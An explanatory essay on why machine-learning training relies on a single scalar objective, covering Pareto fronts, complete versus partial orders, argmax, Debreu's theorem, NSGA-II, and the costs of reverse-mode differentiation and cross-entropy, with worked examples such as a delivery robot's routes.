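# Why gradient descent and Bellman-equation reinforcement learning use a single scalar objective

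## Losses, rewards, value functions and orders

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the program does its job well, almost always by raising or lowering a single real number called a scalar objective. Engineers either lower a loss, which measures error, or raise a reward, which measures success, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

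People who build learning systems usually have more than one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants plenty of power, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding. According to the guide, designers commonly assign a reward or penalty to each goal, add these into a single number, train the system, and then adjust the rewards and penalties until its behaviour is acceptable. Part of the reason they combine the goals before training is technical and comes from gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and the Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning is based.

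### Losses and gradient descent

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, introduce the loss with an example from particle physics. A detector records energy deposits in a set of sensors, and physicists want to know whether an electron or a proton left them. They simulate many particles, so they have readings x with the correct label y, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A neural network with parameters θ turns the readings into a number f(x), and the loss on one particle is the squared error (y − f(x))². The average over all the simulated particles is the training loss, L(θ). However many parameters the network has, each setting of them gets one number. (The averaging already merges thousands of errors into one, but they are all errors of the same kind.)

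The gradient of L, written ∇L, is the vector of its partial derivatives. It has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes and the others stay put. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient-descent step moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The positive number η is the learning rate. *Observational cosmology with Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) applies gradient descent to the function w₁² + w₂² with η = 0.1, starting at (−10, 2.8). The gradient there is (−20, 5.6), so one step leads to (−8, 2.24), and the function falls from 107.84 to about 69.02. Each later step also shrinks both coordinates by a fifth. With η = 1.1, each step would instead multiply both coordinates by −1.2, and the function would grow without limit. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024)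 describes choosing the learning rate as a balance between keeping the step small enough that the slope where it starts still predicts the change in the loss and making it large enough for real progress.

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) presents gradient descent for a differentiable function that takes a list of parameters and returns one real number. Being differentiable and having one output are separate conditions. The obvious loss for the physicists would be the zero-one loss, which is 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. It is a scalar and close to what they care about, but it is not differentiable, and Duarte and colleagues note that it does not pair well with gradient-based methods. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes no labels, so the number of mistakes stays constant and then jumps. Physicists therefore train on the squared error or a similar smooth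 loss, choosing the objective partly to suit the method, even where only one thing matters to them.

Now suppose they want two things, say few errors on electrons and few errors on protons, and decline to average them together. The loss becomes a vector objective, a list of numbers with one entry for each thing that matters:

L(θ) = (L₁(θ), L₂(θ))

Each entry has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian. L₁ and L₂ are computed as before, but the update rule above takes only one gradient. There are now two, and they may point in different directions.

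### Rewards, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, an agent (the program that decides) is in some state (its current situation) and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward for each step and the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action.

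The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a policy that finishes sooner scores slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A factor below 1 also keeps the total finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer could instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, or take the average reward per step, and nothing in the environment determines which to use.

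Chance usually plays a part in what happens, so the quantity of interest is the expected return. The value function of a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ]

E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. For the best possible policy the equation acquires a maximum over actions:

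V*(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] }

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. A Bellman update uses such an equation as an instruction: take the current estimates of the values, work out the right-hand side, and store the answer as the new estimate.

If the reward is a vector, the model becomes a multi-objective Markov decision process. Vamplew and colleagues describe it as identical to the ordinary kind except for the reward, so states, actions, transition probabilities and policies are unchanged. The value of a state becomes a vector, and each entry is an ordinary value function for one objective. The equation for V^π therefore still holds for each entry. In the equation for V*, however, it is no longer obvious what "max" means.

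### Complete orders, partial orders and the Pareto front

Taking a maximum requires comparing scores, and a small example shows what happens when those scores are vectors. A delivery robot has four routes to a customer. Each route has one expected return for punctuality and another for safety, and higher is better for both.

| Route | Punctuality | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
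| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

This process has a single decision. The robot does not choose at random, so there are four policies, one for each route.

If only punctuality counted, the ranking would be A, B, D, C. If only safety counted, it would be C, B, D, A. Each ranking is a complete order, meaning that any two options can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines completeness using the relation "at least as good as": for any two options, the first is at least as good as the second, or the second is at least as good as the first. If both hold, the options tie. A ranking should also be transitive: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. Many writers, including Hayes and colleagues, call a complete order a "total ordering", although mathematicians reserve "total order" for rankings without ties.

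With both scores in play and no agreed way to combine them, the usual comparison is Pareto dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the definition for the return vectors J(π) of two policies over K objectives:

J(π′) dominates J(π) if Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every i from 1 to K, and Jⱼ(π′) > Jⱼ(π) for at least one j.

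Route B dominates D because it scores 4 on both punctuality and safety, while D scores 3 on both. Dominance doesn't rank A against B, because A is six points ahead on punctuality but four points behind on safety. It also leaves A and C, B and C, A and D, and C and D unranked, so it settles only one of the six pairs. A ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared is a partial order.

For losses and costs, the inequalities reverse. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) uses cost vectors, where lower is better in each entry. Subtracting each of the robot's scores from 10 converts the example to costs, with A at (0, 10), B at (6, 6), C at (10, 0) and D at (7, 7), and B still dominates D.

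Being incomparable is different from being tied. If routes A and B were tied, any improvement to B, such as a slight one to (5, 4), would make B better than A. Under Pareto dominance, A and B are still incomparable after that change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes three causes of a gap in a ranking. The robot's owner may have a definite view on how much lateness a given risk is worth, but not have worked it out yet. The owner may have no such view, but could settle on any of several. Or the owner may be unable to weigh lateness against injury at all. The table looks the same in all three cases, but the cause determines whether a single score for each route would record a preference the owner already had or create a new one.

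An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. Routes A, B and C qualify, but D does not. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of the Pareto-optimal options, here (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Hayes and colleagues instead define the front as a set of policies, while *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025) calls the policies the Pareto set and reserves "front" for their values. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines the front for any set of vectors, so the idea does not depend on reinforcement learning. "Optimal" can mislead because *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), like the rest of this literature, uses it for every policy on the front, and there may be many.

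Whether a route is on the Pareto front depends on which other options are available. If roadworks closed route B, nothing would dominate D, so D would become Pareto-optimal even though its scores had not changed. Likewise, a robot that chose between A and C by tossing a fair coin would average (5, 5), which dominates B. Feinstein and colleagues use a similar example to show that random policies can reach Pareto-optimal values that no deterministic policy reaches. The route example therefore confines the robot to one route at a time.

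Even with a scalar reward, which of two policies is better can depend on the starting state. One may be better from the depot and the other from the far side of town. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that scalar values order policies completely at any given state, though not across all states at once, whereas vector values order them only partially even at a single state.

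### Three engineering claims

Engineers and textbooks offer three technical grounds for training on a scalar objective.

1. Picking a best option needs a complete order. The decision-theory course text *transitivity and completeness* gives the rough version, that making a decision seems to require some ordering of the options, with ties possible. Hayes and colleagues put it in terms of policies: when values supply only a partial order, nobody can determine the optimal policy without more information about how to prioritise the objectives.
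2. Backpropagation needs a differentiable scalar. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient for a neural network, working backwards from the loss through the layers to every parameter.
3. Bellman updates need a scalar value. The update for the best policy keeps, for each state, the value of the best action, and the claim is that this value has to be a single number.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. The physicists' count of mislabelled particles ranks any two networks, allowing ties, so it gives a complete order, but gradient descent cannot use it. The equation for V^π holds for vectors of any length, while the equation for V* contains a maximum, which requires a way to rank values. A formula such as a weighted sum would meet all three requirements by turning the vector into one number, with drawbacks that depend on the formula. All three requirements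 concern how training works, unlike the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising expected total scalar reward captures everything people mean by goals.

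## Why picking a best option needs a complete order

Training often relies on argmax, which returns the option with the highest score. If the delivery robot's owner cared only about punctuality, argmax over the four routes would return A, which scores 10. When each route has two scores, "highest" has two possible meanings, which are the same when each route has only one score.

### Greatest and maximal elements

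A greatest element of a menu is an option that is at least as good as every option on it. A maximal element is an option that nothing on the menu beats. The economist Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls greatest elements "optimal" and gives the simplest case where the two ideas come apart. If a menu holds two options that nobody can rank, both are maximal and neither is optimal. (Terms vary: Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use "maximal" to mean greatest.)

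Under Pareto dominance, the four routes have three maximal elements, A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), but no greatest element. A greatest route would have to match both A's 10 for punctuality and C's 10 for safety, and no route does. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, notes that "Pareto optimal" is another term for "maximal", and that with a single reward the set of Pareto-optimal values contains only one number, the maximum. People who work only with scalar rewards therefore have little reason to distinguish "maximal" from "greatest".

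Ties cause less trouble. If two routes shared the top score on the only objective, both would be greatest, and a program could return either. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, returns whichever comes first in the list, and the owner loses nothing. If a program simply returned the first of A, B and C, the order of the list would decide whether the robot was punctual or safe.

### What argmax requires

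Argmax needs a greatest element. Every finite menu has one if and only if the order "at least as good as" is complete and its strict part, "better than", has no cycles. In a cycle, for example, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), a philosophy paper about hard choices, takes the core of this result from Sen's earlier work.

If every menu has a greatest element, then in any menu of two options, one is at least as good as the other, so the order is complete. The order also can't contain a cycle of strict preferences, because each option in the cycle would be worse than another, and a menu of those options would have no greatest element.

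If the order is complete and has no cycles, a search can start at any option on the menu and repeatedly move to one that beats the current option. Without cycles, no option comes up twice, so on a finite menu the search stops at an option that nothing beats. Because the order is complete, that option is at least as good as every other.

For the robot, only the last step fails. Pareto dominance has no cycles, so a search that starts at D moves to B and stops there, but B is not at least as good as A.

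The condition covers every menu, and particular menus can have a greatest element without it. B is greatest on a menu of just B and D. A new route with scores of (10, 10) would be greatest on the full menu, even though A and C would remain incomparable. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021), in *Choice functions and hard choices*, make the same point: a third option may be clearly superior to two that nobody can rank. A designer who knew all the menus in advance might therefore manage with a partial order. In training, though, the menus depend on what the algorithm has found so far, so the designer usually wants the guarantee. (For infinite menus even a complete order is not enough. The numbers below 1 have no greatest member.)

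Being able to compare every pair of options also doesn't guarantee a best one if the preferences can form a cycle. Majority voting is the standard example. Suppose an engineer compares three versions of a model, two at a time, and prefers the one that wins on more tests.

| Version | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q on tests 1 and 3, Q beats R on tests 1 and 2, and R beats P on tests 2 and 3. Under majority rule, each version therefore loses to one of the others, and an engineer who kept replacing the current version with one that beat it would cycle through all three forever. Osborne and Rubinstein contrast majority rule with a unanimity rule, which ranks one option at least as high as another only if every criterion does. The unanimity rule, on which Pareto dominance is based, is transitive but can be incomplete.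 In this table, it doesn't rank any version against another.

One way to resolve a cycle is to change the relation so that X counts as at least as good as Y whenever a chain of comparisons leads from X to Y. P, Q and R then tie, so argmax has an answer and the engineer can pick any of the three. Van Hees and colleagues take this approach and treat it as a further step of deliberation.

Argmax does not require transitivity, which is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. Suppose the engineer treats two versions as tied when their accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point, since smaller gaps may be noise. Among versions at 80.0%, 80.4% and 80.8%, the version at 80.4% ties with both others, but the version at 80.8% beats the one at 80.0%. Every menu of these versions has a greatest element, and on the full menu the versions at 80.4% and 80.8% both qualify. But no score can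 reproduce these comparisons, because the two ties would require all three versions to have the same score. Representing an order by a number therefore requires transitivity as well as completeness.

### When a complete order can become a number

A function represents an order if it gives X at least as high a number as Y exactly when X is at least as good as Y. Every complete and transitive order on a finite set has such a function. Osborne and Rubinstein construct it by assigning 1 to the worst option, or to all the options tied for worst, then 2 to the worst of the rest, and so on.

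They apply this construction to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. This order is lexicographic, meaning that the row decides and the position within it only breaks ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. The construction numbers the seats from 1 to 2,000 in this order. The numbers give only the rank of each seat, so the step from 1,999 to 2,000 may matter far more or far less to the customer than the step from 1 to 2.

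With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive order may have no such function. The function exists exactly when the order has a countable order-dense subset, a condition that Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff and the economist Gerard Debreu. A set is countable if its members can be listed one by one. It is order-dense if, whenever X is better than Y, some member of the set ranks between them, possibly level with one of them. For example, the fractions are a countable order-dense subset of the number line.

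Debreu's theorem often appears in a form that is easier to check. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides by Dean, proves a simple version for convex regions of n-dimensional space, where every complete, transitive and continuous order has a function that represents it. An order is continuous if, whenever two sequences converge and each member of the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the first limit is at least as good as the second. The proof first assigns numbers to a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. It then gives each point in the region the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to points in that set that are no better than it.

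The lexicographic order on the plane is complete and transitive, but not continuous. Suppose the robot's owner puts safety first and uses punctuality only to separate equally safe routes, and both scores can be any real number. A route with safety 1/n and punctuality 0 ranks above a route with safety 0 and punctuality 1, however large n is. But as n grows, the first route's scores approach safety 0 and punctuality 0, and a route with those scores ranks below the second route.

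According to Mandler, Debreu showed in 1954 that no function represents this order. Dean gives a short proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that such a function u(a, p) exists, where a is safety and p is punctuality.

1. For every safety level a, u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1), so the two numbers mark the ends of an interval.
2. If b is a higher safety level than a, then u(b, 1) is greater than u(a, 2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a.
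3. Every real number a therefore has its own interval, and none of the intervals overlap.
4. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for every real number. But the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not.

Argmax nevertheless works with this order on any finite menu. For the robot, a program keeps the safest routes and then picks the most punctual of them, which is C. Python's built-in max function compares pairs of numbers the same way. A complete order is therefore necessary for argmax to work on every menu, but it does not by itself provide a scalar.

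Debreu's result has only a modest practical effect, because a computer stores finitely many values. For the four routes, 11 × safety + punctuality gives C 110, B 48, D 36 and A 10, which matches the lexicographic ranking. If safety scores could differ by as little as 0.001, the multiplier would have to exceed 10,000 to keep punctuality from overriding safety, and it would grow without limit as the scores became finer. Mandler also reports that the economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered list of functions, compared lexicographically, can represent any complete and transitive order, although the list may have to be infinitely long. Thresholded lexicographic learning uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning.

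### Completing a partial order

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its existing rankings. On a finite menu, this can be done by repeatedly removing a maximal element and placing it next in the ranking. Whenever the remaining menu has several maximal elements, someone has to choose which to remove.

The robot's four routes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Dominance requires only that B rank above D, which leaves 12 rankings. B comes first in six of these, A in three and C in three. B's lead is not evidence in its favour, because putting B first already places it above D and the other three routes can then follow in any order. The scores give no reason to prefer any of the 12 rankings. An owner who picks one makes argmax possible by adding a judgement about punctuality and safety that the two objectives did not contain.

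Filling the gaps by treating every unranked pair as tied breaks transitivity, because A would tie with both B and D even though B beats D. A consistent alternative is to rank the routes in layers, with A, B and C tied at the top and D below, but this puts A above D, a pair that dominance left unranked.

Sen disputes that a reasoned choice needs any such completion. He imagines an opponent of terrorism who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After careful reasoning, the man may still be unable to rank the two outcomes, or even to call them equally bad. He can choose to prevent either one, as long as he does not accept a third outcome worse than both. Sen also recalls Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, though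 either would have been better than starving. In an earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen observes that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging the options.

*Optimization and Beyond* opposes this view. It argues that incompleteness prevents a justified choice, but cycles do not, because the chooser can treat the options in a cycle as tied. It also argues that being maximal does not justify picking an option. The disagreement is about justification, not existence, because a finite menu without cycles always has a maximal option. A robot told to "take any route that no other route dominates" could always find a route on such a menu. The first engineering claim is therefore true of picking a best option, but not of picking an option at all.

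### Choices during training

Training involves comparisons at several points, and the need for a complete order varies among them.

- A reinforcement learning agent often takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimated value in its current state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which one state offers two actions with immediate rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1). If only those rewards counted, neither action would dominate.
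- Basic gradient descent applies each update without checking the result, so it makes no comparison between the old parameters and the new ones. Methods with a line search do make one: they try a step and accept it only if the loss falls far enough.
- Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one that performs best on data they left out of training.
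- In hyperparameter search, engineers train several models with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best. Some methods also stop the worse half of the runs partway through, so they have to rank runs in the middle of the list as well as at the top.

A person can supply the missing comparisons for a dozen checkpoints by looking at the scores. Nobody can do that for millions of greedy actions, so the program needs a rule in advance. The rule could be Sen's, to take any maximal option, but this can go wrong when one choice follows another. Suppose a search accepts any change unless the current option dominates the new one. It could move from B to A, because the two are incomparable, and then from A to D for the same reason, even though D is worse than B on both objectives. A stricter search that moved only to dominating options would avoid this mistake, but if it started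 at A it would never leave. Storing every undominated option found so far avoids both problems.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms come close to doing this, so they are a good test of the claim. They keep a population of candidate solutions, create new ones by combining and randomly altering existing ones, and discard some candidates. The best-known multi-objective version is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002.

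In each round, NSGA-II pools the current population with an equal number of new candidates and sorts the pool into layers. The first layer contains every candidate that no other dominates, the second contains those that only members of the first dominate, and so on. The algorithm keeps whole layers, starting from the first, until one is too big for the remaining places. Until then, it does not have to choose between members of the same layer.

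NSGA-II chooses among the candidates in the layer that does not fit by giving each one a single number, its crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours in the layer and divides it by the layer's full range on that objective, then adds up the results. Candidates at either end of the range get an infinite distance. The candidates with the largest distances survive, which keeps the population spread out.

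Suppose the population has two places and the pool consists of the robot's four routes. A, B and C form the first layer and compete for both places. A and C are at the ends, so their crowding distances are infinite, while B's is 10/10 + 10/10 = 2. The algorithm therefore drops B, the only one of the three that scores above zero on both objectives. An owner who wanted a compromise would have kept B, but crowding distance measures how isolated a candidate is and ignores how much lateness a given risk is worth. Crowding distance also depends on the rest of the pool. Without A, B would be at one end of the layer and would survive.

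Layer number and crowding distance together give a complete lexicographic order of the pool, with ties, in which distance matters only within a layer. NSGA-II does not use a complete order on the objectives, but it uses this order of the pool to decide which candidates survive. It could instead cut an oversized layer without a score by dropping members at random, at the risk of losing the ends of the front, or keep the whole layer if memory allowed. Other evolutionary algorithms make the cut with a different single number, hypervolume.

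The tie-breaker decides more comparisons as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have independent random scores on K objectives, and exact ties never occur, the chance that either dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^K. That is one in two for two objectives and one in 512 for ten. With ten objectives, most of a typical population therefore falls into the first layer, and crowding distance makes most of the decisions. When the search ends with a population of incomparable routes, the robot still has to choose one.

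## Why backpropagation starts from a single number

Backpropagation is a special case of automatic differentiation, which computes a function's derivatives by working through the program that evaluates it. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that every numerical program is made up of elementary operations with known derivatives, such as additions and logarithms. The chain rule combines these into the derivative of the whole program, starting either from the inputs (forward mode) or from the outputs (reverse mode, which backpropagation uses).

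### A backward pass by hand

Suppose the physicists who want to tell electrons from protons replace their neural network with a straight line, f(x) = wx + b, where x is a single sensor reading. The parameters are currently w = −1 and b = 3. An electron with a reading of 1 should score 0, and a proton with a reading of 3 should score 1. L₁ is the squared error on the electron, and L₂ is the squared error on the proton. During training the readings stay fixed and the parameters vary, so computing the errors takes two inputs, w and b, and gives two outputs, L₁ and L₂.

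The forward pass evaluates the losses one operation at a time and stores the results.

| Step | Electron | Proton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading x | 1 | 3 |
| Product wx | −1 | −3 |
| Score wx + b | 2 | 0 |
| Error (score minus label) | 2 | −1 |
| Loss (error squared) | 4 | 1 |

The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse. It computes an adjoint for each value, which is the rate at which the final result changes as that value changes. Here there are two final results, the losses L₁ and L₂, so the programmer has to supply a coefficient for each. With coefficients of 1 and 1, the backward pass differentiates L₁ + L₂.

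1. The adjoints of the losses are the coefficients, 1 and 1.
2. The derivative of e² is 2e, so the adjoints of the errors are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2.
3. Subtracting a label or adding b changes nothing in the rates, so the scores and the products also have adjoints of 4 and −2.
4. Both scores depend on b, so its adjoint is the sum, 4 − 2 = 2.
5. Both products depend on w, in proportion to the reading, so its adjoint is 4 × 1 + (−2) × 3 = −2.

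The pass returns (−2, 2), with the entry for w first. Steps 2 and 5 use the errors and the readings, so the program has to keep values from the forward pass.

With coefficients of 1 and 0, the same procedure returns (4, 4), the gradient of L₁. With 0 and 1, it returns (−6, −2), the gradient of L₂. These are the two rows of the Jacobian. For any coefficients u₁ and u₂, one backward pass returns

u₁∇L₁ + u₂∇L₂

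A backward pass computes a vector-Jacobian product, which is a list of coefficients, one for each output, multiplied by the Jacobian. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) computes this product by replacing the outputs with their weighted sum, u₁L₁ + u₂L₂, and then differentiating that one number. A single backward pass therefore always differentiates a weighted sum of the outputs.

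The coefficients affect the gradient's direction. With 1 and 2, the pass returns (−8, 0), so a gradient-descent step would change only w. With 3 and 2, it returns (0, 8), and the step would change only b. If there were just one loss, a different positive coefficient would change only the gradient's length, and the engineer could get the same effect by changing the learning rate. Software can therefore use 1 by default. *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) defines the gradient as the transposed derivative of the function, applied to the number 1.

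The same is true of formulas other than a weighted sum. If the physicists trained on the larger of the two losses, the backward pass would start from that single number, and its first step would give L₁, which is currently larger, a coefficient of 1 and L₂ a coefficient of 0. In general, the coefficients are the derivatives of the formula with respect to each loss, and they change during training.

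### How PyTorch and JAX handle several outputs

Engineers use the PyTorch and JAX libraries to write and train neural networks. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) describes the library's differentiation software as an engine for computing vector-Jacobian products, so one might expect it to accept vectors.

In PyTorch, the command backward() runs a backward pass and needs no arguments when the output is a single number. If the output is a longer list, calling it without arguments produces the error "grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs", which one user posted to PyTorch's forum under the title *Taking derivative of Linear module*. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.backward*, the user then has to supply a list of coefficients of the same shape as the output. PyTorch's *The Fundamentals of Autograd* gives an example with three outputs, each 1,024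 times the corresponding input. With coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 0.0001, the gradients are 102.4, 1,024 and 0.1024. Alternatively, the user can add up the outputs first, which is the same as setting every coefficient to 1.

A physicist can also choose equal coefficients by accident. A related PyTorch command, *torch.autograd.backward*, accepts several scalar losses at once and computes the sum of their gradients. Passing it L₁ and L₂ separately would give (−2, 2) without an error message.

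JAX's grad function is stricter. According to JAX's reference page, the function being differentiated must return a scalar, and even a list holding one number is not allowed. Lightrun's *TypeError*, a copy of a bug report, shows the resulting error and the user's question about whether such a list should count as a scalar. Mathematically, it could also count as one, since putting a number in a list doesn't change its derivatives. For longer outputs, JAX has vjp, which evaluates the function and returns a second function that turns coefficients into a vector-Jacobian product, and jacrev, which computes the whole Jacobian. PyTorch also has a Jacobian function.

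MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, lets a loss function return other values after the scalar loss, but computes the gradient of the loss alone. An engineer can record a second objective this way during training, though recording it doesn't affect the parameters.

### The cost of more outputs

Forward mode follows a small change in one parameter through to every output. In the physicists' example, raising w by a tiny amount d changes the products by d and 3d, and the losses by about 4d and −6d. This run gives one column of the Jacobian, (4, −6), and a second run, for b, gives the other, (4, −2). A backward pass instead gives a row, which holds the derivatives of one loss with respect to every parameter. With two parameters and two losses, both methods take two runs, but a neural network has far more parameters than losses, so backward mode needs far fewer runs.

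For n parameters and m outputs, Baydin and colleagues put the cost of the full Jacobian at about m × c times the cost of the function in reverse mode and n × c times in forward mode. The constant c is below 6 and typically 2 to 3. For a network with a billion parameters, taking c as 3, the costs in evaluations of the function are:

| Mode | One loss | Ten losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse | 3 | 30 |
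| Forward | 3 billion | 3 billion |

If one evaluation took a tenth of a second, reverse mode would compute the gradient of one loss in 0.3 seconds, while forward mode would take nine and a half years.

The result for one loss is known as the cheap gradient principle. Computing the gradient of a scalar function takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, however many parameters there are. Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, gives an upper bound of 4 on this multiple for arithmetic, while Ye says it is often about 4 to 5. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, report 5 to 10 for typical running times and note that reverse mode also has to keep a record of the forward pass. In a timing test on a formula from physics, the 2015 survey by Baydin and colleagues found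 that the reverse-mode gradient took about twice as long as the formula itself, whether there were 8 variables or 50. The forward-mode gradient took 2.7 times as long with 8 variables and 7.7 times as long with 50.

The saving comes from the order of multiplication. The Jacobian of a deep network is a product of matrices, one for each layer. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) considers layers with D inputs and D outputs. Reverse mode starts from a scalar, so it only multiplies a list of D numbers by each layer's matrix in turn. If D is 1,000, each step takes a million multiplications, whereas multiplying two of the matrices together takes a billion. Ten losses would need ten lists, and so ten million multiplications per layer.

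The amount of computation rises steadily with the number of outputs, with no jump between one and two. In the table, ten losses take ten times as much computation as one, but still a hundred million times less than forward mode. Reverse mode remains efficient because ten outputs are few compared with the network's billion parameters.

Ten gradients may even take less than ten times as much computation as one, because they can share a forward pass. If the forward pass accounts for one of the three units, the total is 21 instead of 30. The backward passes can also run in parallel. In a JAX guide, 128 of them took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. That model has only three weights, though, and a large network that already keeps its processor busy would probably gain much less.

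Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Even with one loss, reverse mode has to store intermediate values, and in the worst case this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Programs can reduce it by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. PyTorch normally frees the values after a backward pass, so an engineer who wants a second pass for a second loss has to set it to keep them.

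The gradients also take up memory. Each has one entry per parameter, so at four bytes per entry, one gradient for a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes, as much as the parameters do, and ten take 40 gigabytes. PyTorch keeps one running total for each parameter and adds every new gradient to it, so an engineer who wants ten separate gradients has to copy each one out and reset the total before the next pass. Computing all ten in a single sweep does not avoid the memory problem because, as Ye explains, the sweep then has to carry ten adjoints for every intermediate value. A weighted sum of the gradients needs only one pass and 4 gigabytes. Methods that combine several gradients in other ways usually need extra memory to keep them separate.

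Forward mode has a variant that needs less computation and handles any number of outputs, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Baydin and colleagues (2022) pick a random direction in the space of parameters, use one forward run to find the slope of the loss in that direction, and multiply the direction by the slope. Suppose the physicists apply this to L₁ + L₂, whose gradient is (−2, 2), and each entry of the direction is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the entries have the same sign, the slope is 0 and so is the estimate. If the signs differ, the estimate is (−4, 4). The two cases are equally likely, so the average estimate is (−2, 2), which equals the gradient.

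The same run gives the slopes of L₁ and L₂ separately, so it could estimate ten gradients with little more computation than one. Baydin and colleagues trained some networks up to twice as fast as with backpropagation. But with directions of this kind, the squared length of the estimate is on average n times that of the true gradient, so for a billion parameters, nearly all of each estimate would be noise.

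The claim that backpropagation needs a differentiable scalar is therefore too strong, because the output doesn't have to be a scalar. A function with ten outputs has a Jacobian, and both libraries can compute it with extra passes and memory. The scalar constraint comes from these extra requirements and from the libraries' interfaces.

### Why accuracy gives way to cross-entropy

The requirement that the objective be differentiable is harder to give up than the requirement that it be a scalar. The pair (L₁, L₂) is differentiable but not a scalar, and two backward passes recover everything gradient descent could use. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a scalar, but like the count of mistakes it changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and extra backward passes would return more zeros.

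The smooth loss that engineers train on instead is called a surrogate loss, and for classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. For the physicists, the network would turn its score z into a probability that the particle is a proton:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The cross-entropy for one particle is the negative logarithm of the probability p the network gave to the correct label. Suppose a proton gets p = 0.4, and the program calls a particle a proton only if p is above 0.5. The loss is 0.92. If training raises p to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.80 even though the program still mislabels the proton. Accuracy would not change until p passed 0.5.

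The gradient that Ye derives implies that the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a proton and 0 for an electron. For a badly misjudged proton with p = 0.01, the slope is −0.99. The squared error (y − p)² is also smooth, but its slope for the same proton is only about −0.02, because p hardly changes with z when p is near 0 or 1. Cross-entropy therefore corrects this confident mistake about fifty times as strongly.

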